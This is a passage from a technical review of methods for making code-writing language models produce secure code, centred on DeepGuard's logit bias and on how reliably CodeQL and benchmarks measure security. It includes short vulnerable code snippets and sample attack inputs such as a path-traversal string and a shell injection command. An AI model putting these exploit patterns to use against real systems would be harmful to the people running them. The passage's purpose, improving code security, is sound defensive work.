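Seed-Coder-8B gained 5.3 percentage points from the first four extra attempts and only 3.6 from the next 20. If its attempts had been independent, each with a 72.1% chance of success, it would have solved nearly every task within five. In all three models, at least 60% of the improvement came within five attempts, so most of the benefit takes about half the computation of re-scoring every 4 tokens.

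A higher temperature makes the programs more varied but each one less reliable. At a temperature of 0.8, DeepGuard's chance of producing a correct and secure program falls from 80.7% to 68.9%. Several varied programs could still be more likely to include a correct and secure one than several similar programs, but Huang and colleagues publish sec-pass scores only for single attempts, so we can't tell from their results.

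Someone or something also has to choose among the programs. Suppose the software tests each program in turn and delivers the first one that works and passes a security check. If a share q of the working programs is secure, and the check wrongly rejects a share f of the secure ones and misses a share m of the insecure ones, then the chance that the delivered program is secure is

q(1 − f) / (q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m).

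This formula doesn't include the number of programs. Generating more programs raises the chance that one passes, but it doesn't make the passing program any safer. Once one has passed, only a better check or a model that writes secure code more often can improve the result.

On Seed-Coder-8B, 72.5% of the working programs are secure with DeepGuard's training but without its bias. If runs were independent, adding a check that wrongly rejects 10% of secure programs and misses 20% of insecure ones would make 92.2% of the delivered programs secure, close to the 93.2% that DeepGuard achieves with the bias and no check. This would take an average of 1.7 runs per delivered program, slightly more than re-scoring every 64 tokens would take. The same check with the bias on would raise the secure share to 98.4%.

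These figures depend heavily on the check, and real checks are often less accurate than the one assumed here. The result is also worse when the programs are similar, because a check that misses a flaw in one will usually miss it in the others. If every attempt at a task is insecure, the software delivers either a program whose flaw the check missed or nothing.

A model reads a finished program much faster than it writes one. One pass over 300 tokens takes perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds, less than the time needed to write five tokens at DeepGuard's measured speed. Functional tests and a static analyser take additional time, which none of these comparisons include. The developer also needs tests for the task, while setting the bias requires only the prompt.

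Re-scoring could still be worthwhile if a refreshed bias corrected mistakes that the model makes in every run, since repeated sampling can't find a secure program that the model never writes. A test would compare the sec-pass rates of re-scoring and repeated sampling given equal computing time. If each token needed scoring only once, re-scoring would have to outperform one ordinary run rather than 35.

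## Which vulnerabilities does a bias fixed at the prompt miss?

On Seed-Coder-8B, 100 of the 1,700 programs that DeepGuard wrote worked but were insecure, which is as many as a single test scenario would produce if every program for it were vulnerable. Huang and colleagues chart the results by scenario for this model and one other, but they don't analyse why particular programs stayed insecure. Most of the failures below are therefore inferred from how the bias works, with support from tests of models without the bias.

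The table shows which other methods could catch each kind of flaw. A final check can be a test, a static analyser or a model that reviews the finished program. Most entries are inferences, because no study has compared all five methods on the same flaws.

| Failure | Re-scoring | Co-decoding | Hard constraint | Revision | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk appears while the model writes | barely | possibly | if someone foresees it | if the model notices | often |
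| Token is safe in one place and dangerous in another | no | possibly | yes, for a known phrase | if the model notices | often |
| Missing check | barely | possibly | yes, but perhaps in the wrong place | if the model notices | sometimes |
| Missing permission rule | no | unlikely | if its author knows the policy | unlikely | with a test of the policy |
| Weakness type absent from training | barely | sometimes | if someone writes the rule | sometimes | if it covers the type |
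| Harmless-looking prompt | partly | possibly | if someone foresees the risk | if the model notices | often |
| Safeguard in another file | no | unlikely | if the rule names the safeguard | if one edit is enough | sometimes |
| Hosted model | only by the provider | only by the provider | limited | only by the provider | yes |

### Risks that appear while the model writes

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns a saved report. The model takes the report's name from the web request and uses it forty lines later:

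```python
name = request.args["report"]
# forty lines of other code
return open("/srv/reports/" + name).read()
```

A visitor who submits `../../etc/passwd` can read a file outside the reports folder. The last line would be safe if `name` came from a fixed list. DeepGuard's bias is the same in both cases because it is computed before the model writes either line. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed bias can't adjust to risks that emerge only after a longer stretch of code, but they don't measure how often this leads to a vulnerability.

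The model's own logits depend on the earlier code, so the model may still write a safe last line, but the bias doesn't help it connect the two lines.

Re-scoring would change little, because a few dangerous tokens barely move the average score. A larger multiplier would only scale up the same token scores, which contain no information about where `name` came from.

In co-decoding, the security model reads the whole program at every step, so it could in principle connect the lines. But CoSec's security model is small and was trained on individual functions. A static analyser such as CodeQL is better suited to finding this flaw because it can trace data from an untrusted source to a sensitive operation.

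### Tokens that are safe in one place and dangerous in another

```python
log.info("Loaded {} rows".format(count))
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{}'".format(name))
```

The first line is harmless, but the second lets a visitor's text change the database query. The token `format` has a score of −1.00 in the token prior, so DeepGuard's formula gives it the same penalty in both lines.

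The bias can also boost a token that insecure code uses. In the directory listing task, the original model's insecure program already called `subprocess.check_output(cmd, shell=True)`. The token `subprocess` has a score of 0.75, so it gets the same boost whether or not `shell=True` follows. The token `shell` would be a better target, but it isn't in Huang and colleagues' list of the strongest scores, where the mildest penalty is −0.27. Unless they filtered it out as noise, its penalty is no larger than 0.27. The bias could then make a neutral token more likely than `shell` only if `shell` had been less than about 1.31 times as likely.

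The score for `args` may also be misleading. Huang and colleagues describe `args` as a validation term, and it has the maximum score of 1.00. But in their web examples, `request.args` is where the visitor's text enters the program. Depending on how the model splits this expression into tokens, the bias may make the model more likely to write code that reads untrusted input.

Yan and Yao found a related limit with steering vectors. Steering the most influential attention heads cut the share of vulnerable programs by 45.1 percentage points for unsafe deserialization but by only 17.7 for code injection. Most repairs for both replaced a dangerous function, but the code injection repairs replaced many different ones. A fixed bias with one score per token would probably also work less well when the right replacement varies.

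A hard constraint that forbids the whole phrase `shell=True` can separate the two directory listings far better than a score for `subprocess` does. Static analysers also tend to handle such cases well. Rahman and colleagues note that they excel at flagging dangerous code that is present, such as `eval` on a user's input.

### Checks that the model leaves out

Rahman and colleagues describe missing checks as the dominant pattern in insecure programs. A bias can help with these only by making the model more likely to start the check at the right place.

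DeepGuard's null pointer example shows that this can work. After the line that allocates memory for `p`, the model can write `p` to use the memory or `if` to check that the allocation succeeded. The bias favours `if`, and once the model has written `if (p ==`, its own logits probably favour `NULL`, so changing one token can produce the whole check. But the example comes from the full system, which includes retrained weights, and Huang and colleagues don't show what the retrained model writes without the bias.

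An incomplete check is harder to fix:

```c
int read_at(int *a, int n, int i) {
    if (i < n) return a[i];
    return -1;
}
```

This function accepts a negative index, even though it contains `if` and `return`, which both have the maximum score. A correct condition could begin with `i >= 0`. Both versions start with `if (i` and first differ at the comparison sign. Either sign can belong to a good check, so a fixed score for each sign can't indicate which one is missing.

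Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *A.S.E 2.0*. They built 145 tasks from publicly registered vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. They removed a passage of code from each project, had models rewrite it, and ran functional tests and a working exploit on the result. In one task, the passage reads the width and height of a GIF image. GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed every functional test, but an image with zero width made it divide by zero.

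This happened in every run with four different selections of project code in the prompt. A fifth selection included the project's reader for another image format, which rejects images with zero width or height. With that example in the prompt, GPT-5.4 copied the check and its code resisted the exploit in every run. The model could write the check but needed a specific cue to do so, and a general preference for `if` doesn't provide one.

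Missing checks are also difficult for static analysers. Rahman and colleagues found that analysers reported a relevant flaw in only 15% of programs that worked but were insecure, and in 12% of secure ones. Their own method, SPLASH, has a model reread the finished program under two instructions, one to review its security and one to review its style. For each token, the software computes

d = ln P_style − ln P_security,

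where P is the probability that the reviewing model would reproduce the token unchanged. If a check is missing before a line, the security review makes the model more likely to insert one there, so the next token of the existing program becomes less likely and d rises. SPLASH adds up the positive values in each statement and prefers the program whose worst statement has the lowest total.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on sets of samples that included both secure and insecure working programs. SPLASH picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. It also ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs. The labels for that test came partly from static analysers, so the result is weak evidence of how well SPLASH locates flaws that analysers can't detect, including many missing checks.

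### Permissions and other unwritten rules

```python
@app.route("/invoice/<int:number>")
@login_required
def invoice(number):
    return show(Invoice.get(number))
```

Suppose a program lets any logged-in customer read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. A secure version would contain all the same tokens, plus a line that compares the invoice's owner with the current user. The program is already correct if invoices are public records, so whether it needs that line depends on who may see them, which the prompt might not specify.

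Even the strongest models rarely handle such rules unprompted. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities to six coding agents, which are models that can read and edit files and run commands. The task descriptions covered only what the software should do. The table shows the share of attempts that were both correct and secure, pooled over the six agents.

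| Type of weakness | Correct and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 0.7% |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server contact an address the attacker chooses. Preventing it requires deciding which addresses to refuse, just as preventing information exposure requires deciding which data to withhold. Preventing memory errors usually requires only a check close to the code that uses the memory.

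Wu and colleagues then added one sentence asking for secure code and reran four of the agents. The share of correct and secure answers rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of them and by 1.1 for the fourth. But information exposure and request forgery were still among the lowest-scoring vulnerability types, so a general request for security didn't lead the models to work out these policies.

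None of these agents used a logit bias, so the results show how difficult the flaws are rather than how DeepGuard would perform. DeepGuard has little basis for preventing them, though, because none of the nine weakness types in its training data concerns user permissions, and its token scores can't represent which users may do what. Someone who knows the permission policy could write a hard constraint or a test for it.

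### Weakness types absent from training

One of the four new weakness types in DeepGuard's additional test is incorrect file permissions:

```c
open("config.txt", O_CREAT | O_WRONLY, 0666);
open("config.txt", O_CREAT | O_WRONLY, 0600);
```

The first line requests permission for every user on the machine to read and change the file, while the second restricts access to its owner. The lines differ only in two digits. Digits appear throughout ordinary code, so a fixed score for `6` or `0` would be a poor guide to security.

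For unsafe deserialization, the important tokens may have scores of zero. Neither `pickle` nor `yaml` is among the tokens with the strongest scores that Huang and colleagues list. A token that never appeared in the training programs has a score of zero, which no multiplier can change. If the secure and insecure options both have zero scores, the bias doesn't change the odds between them. Any improvement would then have to come from general tokens such as `if`, or from the retrained weights.

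Huang and colleagues report that DeepGuard maintains high security on the 12 scenarios for all five models, while SVEN's security drops more for some models, including DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. However, they chart only sec@1_pass, which can rise while correctness falls if a method breaks insecure programs, as happened with the random token scores.

Huang and colleagues don't report pass@1 or sec-pass@1 for these scenarios, so their results can't rule this out. They also don't report scores with the bias switched off, which would show whether any transfer comes from the bias or the training.

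### Prompts that look harmless

If the security analyzer gives a prompt a score of 0.95, the bias is multiplied by only 0.05, so it can change which token the model picks only when the leading tokens have nearly equal logits.

A harmless description can still lead to insecure code. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks is to rebuild a Java service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The specification requires each entry to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping". Kimi-K3, one of the six models, wrote:

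```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

With this loader's default settings, the uploaded file can specify which Java classes the program creates. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted loader and passed both sets of tests.

Huang and colleagues don't publish scores for individual prompts, so we don't know whether DeepGuard's analyzer would give this specification a high score. The HumanEval results suggest that the analyzer also makes the opposite mistake and applies a substantial bias to harmless tasks. Someone who controls part of the prompt could word it to get a high score, which would weaken the bias.

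Still, the task is often a good guide to risk. Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained 57% of the variation in whether working programs were insecure, compared with 6% for the model. The weakness type alone predicted insecurity with an AUROC of 0.77. But they took the type from the benchmark's labels, whereas DeepGuard has to infer the risk from the prompt.

Re-scoring could strengthen the bias once risky code appears, but the model may already have written the dangerous call by then, and a stronger bias affects only later tokens. Revision and final checks can still correct that call.

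### Code spread over several files

Huang and colleagues tested DeepGuard mainly on single functions, and they acknowledge that this doesn't fully cover vulnerabilities that depend on several files. Xu and colleagues tested SPARK on separate programming questions. Neither method has results for a whole repository.

In a repository, the information needed for a secure answer is often in another file. Experts reviewed Yu, Fan and colleagues' 145 tasks and judged that only 38 gave a programmer enough information in the task description and the file to be edited to infer the security requirement. Another 99 also required code from elsewhere in the project, and for the remaining eight even that wasn't enough.

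When the prompt contained only the edited file, six models wrote working code 56.9% of the time, but only 12.6% of all their answers were both working and secure. For access control, that share was 2.0%. When the prompt also included the relevant safeguards and the code that handles the untrusted data, the share rose to 24.8% overall and 17.6% for access control.

One task comes from OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records. Before the repair, anyone with an account could amend a patient's record. The correct permission check appeared in a different file:

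```php
aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment', ...)
```

When the prompt contained only the edited file, none of the 18 attempts was secure. General security advice produced one secure program. The others either checked only that the user had logged in or required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians who needed access. When the prompt included the correct check, 12 of the 18 were secure, but four programs ran the check only after processing the request.

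DeepGuard's table can't favour `aclCheckCore` specifically, because the name belongs to one project and its tokens also occur in other names. A hard constraint could require the call, but would also need to require that it comes first. Re-scoring wouldn't help if the file with the check isn't in the prompt.

Coding agents can look for such files themselves, but they often don't. Yu, Fan and colleagues found that agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs, and in 41% of those runs they didn't use it. When agents saw and used the safeguard, 34.5% of the results were correct and secure, compared with 12.7% when they never saw it.

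Agents also copy insecure code from the project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave five agents 20 C and C++ tasks in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure. On average, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

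A prompt-conditioned bias would probably do little to stop a model from copying insecure code nearby. When a model copies code, it tends to give the next token of the copy a high probability, which a bounded bias can't overcome. The insecure example would also barely change the analyzer's average, since the agents that Yu, Fan and colleagues tested read well over 100,000 tokens per run.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily make the result less secure, however. All six agents that Wu and colleagues tested had at least as high a share of correct and secure answers when rebuilding a large part of a repository as when filling in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function can lead a model to reproduce the original flaw.

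Final checks catch some of these flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The review covered only vulnerable programs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Static analysis was weaker in Yu, Fan and colleagues' tests, missing 40% of the working programs that the exploit broke and flagging 27% of those that resisted it.

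### Hosted models

Many developers use models that run on a provider's servers and return only text. DeepGuard can't run on such a model without the provider's help, because its analyzer reads hidden states and its training changes the weights. SPARK's bias also needs access to the model's internals. Xu and colleagues therefore used only the prompt cue with commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

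The cue's benefit varied widely. In Python, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's share of safe programs to 71.8%, from 25.4% when the prompt only asked for secure code. In C++, it raised GPT-5.5's share only from 64.8% to 66.2%.

A provider can let users adjust logits without revealing hidden states, as OpenAI has done with the `logit_bias` setting on some of its models. A developer could use such a setting to apply a static version of DeepGuard's bias. They would need to rebuild the token prior for the hosted model's vocabulary, which requires only the training pairs and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. They could set the bias's strength to a constant or estimate it by running DeepGuard's analyzer on an open model.

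No one has published a test of this arrangement, and it would probably be weaker than full DeepGuard. On Seed-Coder-8B, the static bias achieved only 28% of the full bias's gain, even with retrained weights. A setting that can effectively block individual tokens could also enforce simple bans, but banning one token of `shell=True` would also block harmless uses of that token.

Co-decoding would need the hosted model's probability for each proposed token, and a separate request for every token would be slow. Checking the finished program needs only its text. SPLASH, for example, can use a local model to review code from any source. A reviewer from a different model family may also catch flaws that the first model tends to repeat. The best of Wu and colleagues' six agents produced correct and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks, but for 44.0% of the tasks, at least one of the six did.

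## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

DeepGuard's security scores rely on one scanner, CodeQL, and cover 17 short tasks and open models with at most eight billion parameters. Other researchers have measured how often CodeQL is right, and one group has rerun DeepGuard.

### How often is CodeQL right?

Xu and colleagues ran CodeQL on 800 programs from CyberNative, half of them labelled safe and half unsafe. It flagged 150 of the unsafe programs and 148 of the safe ones, so a flagged program was about as likely to be safe as unsafe, and 50.2% of the verdicts were correct. They then labelled 142 model-written Python programs by hand. CodeQL flagged 20 of the 60 vulnerable programs and 41 of the 82 secure ones, for an accuracy of 43.0%.

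A larger study had a milder result. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people review 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for tasks that each target one weakness type. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, while CodeQL passed 80%. CodeQL caught only 34% of the vulnerable programs, though two thirds of its alerts were right. The paper reports that CodeQL's results matched the reviewers' judgments on 61% of the programs, but the figures above imply about 68%.

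Such errors don't automatically inflate a method's gain. Suppose a scanner flags a share r of the vulnerable programs and a share f of the secure ones. If S is the true secure share, the measured share is

M = S(1 − f) + (1 − S)(1 − r).

If a method raises S by ΔS and the error rates stay the same, M rises by (r − f)ΔS. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, r is 34% and f works out at about 11%, so a true gain of 20 points would be measured as a gain of about 5. On Xu and colleagues' 800 programs, r and f are nearly equal, so even a method that made every program secure would hardly change the score.

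The greater danger is that a method changes the error rates. It might remove the flaws that CodeQL detects and leave the ones it misses, so that r falls and the code looks safer than it is. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, GPT-4o had already criticised and revised the programs, and some of the remaining flaws were subtle. The scanners missed one program that used a regular expression to restrict redirects to `example.com` but could still accept `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to a different site.

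Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, describe a vulnerable function written by SVEN, a hardened model. The function decodes a token from a web request and passes it to `cPickle.loads`, which lets an attacker run arbitrary code. CodeQL missed the vulnerability, apparently because it lost track of the untrusted data inside a `try` block. The Python scanner Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the function.

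### Does it help to know the weakness in advance?

Researchers who use CodeQL can reply that code from their benchmarks is easier to check. In the directory listing task, the query only has to determine whether the visitor's text reaches a shell command, whereas a general scan has to find any kind of flaw in unfamiliar code. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them specific to particular scenarios, and treats the result as a proxy for security. Xu and colleagues disagree with this use of static tools, which they consider useful for finding unknown flaws in large codebases but unsuitable for scoring specific benchmarks.

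DeepGuard's own scores support the reply on false alarms. Huang and colleagues measured a secure share of 93.2% among working programs on two models. If CodeQL wrongly flagged 11% of secure programs, no method could score above 89%, so the false alarm rate on their benchmark must be below 11%.

The reply is less convincing about flaws that CodeQL misses. Firouzi and Ghafari also knew each task's weakness type in advance and counted only that type, yet CodeQL still missed two thirds of the vulnerable programs. Queries written for a single scenario may miss fewer. Checking the programs by hand would take fairly little work, because at a temperature of 0.1 many of the 1,700 programs per model are probably near-duplicates.

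### A judge trained on the same data

Xu and colleagues trained their own judge from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. It was right on 95.5% of the 800 CyberNative programs and 83.8% of the 142 hand-labelled ones.

The first figure partly reflects the judge's training on the same dataset. Larger general models scored only 57.5% to 63.1% on the 800 programs, mainly because they flagged many of the safe ones; GPT-5.5 flagged 305 of the 400. It may flag code too readily, or many of the "safe" answers may contain other flaws. In either case, a judge trained on the dataset's labels would learn to reproduce them.

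The second figure is more informative, but it covers only Python, and the judge's error rate seems to depend on the method that produced the code. The judge wrongly flagged 10 of the 82 secure programs, or 12%. At that rate, a perfectly secure model would score about 88%, yet the four open models scored 90.8% to 98.6% in Python with BRACE, the prompt-based successor to SPARK. The small sample could explain the lower end of that range but probably not the upper end. Perhaps BRACE's programs contain obvious safeguards that make the judge more likely to rate them as secure. The judge also never runs a program, so it can pass one that doesn't work.

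### DeepGuard on other models and new weaknesses

Wang and colleagues compared DeepGuard with their own method, SecVecCoder, which edits a model's weights. On the four models both groups used, their sec-pass@1 scores for DeepGuard are within 1.7 points of Huang and colleagues' figures. They also added two StarCoder2 models and published full results for the 12 scenarios that test weakness types absent from DeepGuard's training.

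Each cell in the table gives the original model's score, followed by DeepGuard's.

| Model | Main test, sec-pass@1 | New types, pass@1 | New types, sec-pass@1 | New types, sec@1_pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.5% / 80.5% | 80.0% / 70.3% | 73.3% / 70.3% | 91.6% / 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 60.0% / 73.4% | 41.7% / 39.7% | 36.7% / 37.0% | 88.0% / 93.2% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 57.6% / 69.6% | 63.3% / 39.0% | 57.5% / 39.0% | 90.8% / 100% |
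| DeepSeek 6.7B | 66.1% / 68.7% | 67.7% / 62.0% | 51.3% / 48.7% | 75.8% / 78.5% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2% / 59.5% | 59.2% / 36.0% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 74.7% / 100% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 58.2% / 67.8% | 47.5% / 33.7% | 46.7% / 29.3% | 98.3% / 86.9% |

On the main test, DeepGuard improved five of the six models, by an average of 8.3 points over all six. On the new weakness types, it produced fewer correct and secure programs than the original model in five of six cases, and the average fell from 51.6% to 43.4%. For these tests, Huang and colleagues published only the secure share of working programs, which rose from 86.5% to 93.1%. In the full results, much of this apparent improvement comes with a loss of working programs.

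Each of the 12 scenarios is worth 8.3 points, so the average loss amounts to one scenario, and the 17.4-point loss on StarCoder2-7B amounts to about two. But SVEN, which was trained on the same nine weakness types, beat all six original models on the same tests and averaged 60.4%, so a loss on these tests isn't inevitable.

The StarCoder2 results on the main test also depend heavily on the measure. With DeepGuard, 99.2% of StarCoder2-3B's working programs were secure, up from 68.5%, but only 60.0% of its programs worked, down from 89.4%, so sec-pass@1 fell slightly. StarCoder2-7B also lost many working programs, but its security gain outweighed this loss. Wang and colleagues didn't test DeepGuard with its bias off, so it isn't clear whether the bias or the training caused these losses.

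Their timings support Huang and colleagues' claim that the prompt-conditioned bias adds little time. Compared with the original models, writing 20 tokens took 5% to 15% longer with DeepGuard and about twice as long with CoSec. The original models needed 19 to 28 milliseconds per token, which is close to the speed in DeepGuard's 300-token test but much slower than the 3 milliseconds per token in its 20-token test.

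This agreement shows that other researchers can reproduce DeepGuard's main results, but not that the programs are secure, because Wang and colleagues used the same tasks and also relied on CodeQL. SecVecCoder's average of 78.9% on the main test, against DeepGuard's 69.9%, is probably inflated too, because Wang and colleagues chose its strength setting by comparing scores on the same 17 scenarios.

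### Rivals that depend on their set-up

A method's lead over other methods is less reliable than its own score, because the other methods' results can vary greatly between studies. On the four models that both studies tested, SafeCoder's average sec-pass@1 was 57.6% in Huang and colleagues' tests and 75.5% in Wang and colleagues'. DeepGuard averaged about 73% in both, which put it almost 16 points above SafeCoder in the first study and more than two points below it in the second. Wang and colleagues trained SafeCoder with its default settings and its original data, which has far more examples than DeepGuard's 803 pairs.

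CoSec's gains can almost disappear when the test set-up changes. Li and colleagues found that CoSec raised the security rate in their own tests. In the first version of the SPARK paper, however, Xu and colleagues found that an average of 30.8% of programs were safe with CoSec, compared with 30.3% with a prompt alone. The revised paper gives 33.3% with CoSec and 33.9% with a prompt alone.

Xu and colleagues used the 350-million-parameter CodeGen as the security model, even when the main model was a Qwen or a Gemma, whereas Li and colleagues paired models from the same family so that their tokens matched. The acceptance rule also differs. As Xu and colleagues describe their version, the software tests the main model's token instead of the security model's, and keeps it if

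P_main(main model's token) / P_security(security model's token) > 0.3.

The denominator can't exceed 1, so any token that the main model gives a probability above 30% passes automatically. A main model that prefers `os` by 4 to 1 would always keep it, whatever the security model predicts. If the software works as described, co-decoding should score close to the prompt, and such a score is weak evidence about co-decoding in general.

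Comparing scores across papers is harder still. Tessa and colleagues reviewed how five methods were evaluated and found different tasks, scanners and measures. For example, SVEN's developers used CodeQL on their own scenarios, while PromSec, which repeatedly revises the prompt, was tested with Bandit for Python and another scanner for Java. A security rate of 80% in one paper therefore can't be compared with 80% in another. The review is a position paper and much of its argument is hypothetical, but measurements by the same group point to the same conclusion.

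*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports that SVEN's score fell from 66.3% to 7.0% when programs had to work and pass every analyser. Between 37% and 60% of the methods' outputs didn't work. The 7.0% may be too low, because a false alarm from any one analyser fails a program. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) examined programs that had worked before hardening and found that methods often removed the vulnerable code or produced junk. Sec-pass@1 protects DeepGuard's main result from this inflation, because a program with its function removed should fail the unit test.

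### Tests that attack the program

An executable security test runs the program with hostile input and checks what happens. For the directory listing, it could submit `photos; touch /tmp/x` and check whether `/tmp/x` was created. The result doesn't depend on whether a scanner recognises the code, so it avoids most of CodeQL's problems. CWEval uses such tests, and BaxBench extends them to complete web backends. It starts each server, sends ordinary requests to check that it works, and then tries real exploits.

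These tests are also limited, because they detect only the attacks written into them. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that exploits can't reach a BaxBench server that fails to start, so broken code lowers the attack success rate. Counting only programs that pass both kinds of test again corrects for this. The same paper avoids scoring security with the analysers that guided the model, because that would be circular.

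Scores tend to be much lower on executable tests. With Hu and colleagues' entropy gate, StarCoder-7B had a security rate of 82.6% on the established security scenarios. On CWEval, it produced a correct and secure program for only 35.2% of the tasks, even with ten attempts at each. Scanner errors explain at most part of this gap, because the tasks differ and the CWEval score also requires working code.

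Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested DeepGuard on CWEval or BaxBench. Xu and colleagues ran BRACE on 308 BaxBench tasks with Gemma-4-31B. BRACE raised the share of backends that both worked and were secure from 33.8% to 42.2%, compared with 37.3% for a simple request for secure code. The share that worked at all fell from 65.9% to 62.0% with BRACE. Of the 26 additional successes, 17 were in Go and only one was in JavaScript. This is good evidence that a security cue can stop real attacks, but there is no comparable evidence for a logit bias.

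### Seventeen scenarios

If the 1,700 programs that each model wrote were independent, a score of 75% would have a standard error of about one percentage point. If the programs for each scenario all succeeded or all failed, there would be only 17 independent results, and the standard error would be about 10.5 points. Because the programs were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, the true standard error is probably closer to 10.5 points.

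Comparing two methods on the same scenarios removes some of this uncertainty, but a few changed results can still decide the outcome. If a method fixes three scenarios and breaks one, its score rises by almost 12 points, slightly more than DeepGuard's average gain in Huang and colleagues' tests. But if fixes and breaks were equally likely, at least three of four changes would still be fixes 31% of the time.

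The evidence for DeepGuard is stronger than this because it improved nearly every model. But every model was tested on the same scenarios, so a quirk in one scenario could inflate DeepGuard's gains on several models at once. Adding scenarios would therefore help more than adding samples or models.

### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

Within the range tested, DeepGuard's gain doesn't consistently grow or shrink with model size. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it was about the same for the two Qwen models, much smaller for the larger DeepSeek model than for the smaller one, and greater for the larger StarCoder2 model. The largest model in either study of DeepGuard has eight billion parameters. Tessa and colleagues warn against assuming that results from such models apply to systems like GPT-4 and Claude, and neither study offers evidence that they do.

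Prompt-based methods provide an indirect clue. Xu and colleagues used CWEval to measure how much BRACE adds to a simple request for secure code. The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was both correct and secure.

| Model | Request for secure code | BRACE | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.3% | 42.9% | 12.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.7% | 59.7% | 10.9 |
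| Gemma-4-31B | 79.0% | 82.4% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 65.5% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.9% | 78.2% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.4% | 89.1% | 1.7 |

The two largest models, which are also the newest, gained least. They already solved most of the tasks when the prompt just asked for secure code, so they had less room to improve. Harder tests leave more room, and on BaxBench BRACE still raised Gemma-4-31B's score 4.9 points above its score with that simple request. Xu and colleagues measured BRACE's gains on commercial models with optional reasoning switched off, so those results may not match ordinary use.

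As models get larger, a logit bias could lose its effect sooner than a prompt cue. A cue can change the whole plan of a program, while DeepGuard's bias can only reverse choices between tokens with fairly close probabilities. If larger models are more certain of their remaining insecure choices, the bias will not reverse them. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B have open weights, so researchers could measure how certain these models are of their insecure choices and train DeepGuard on both.
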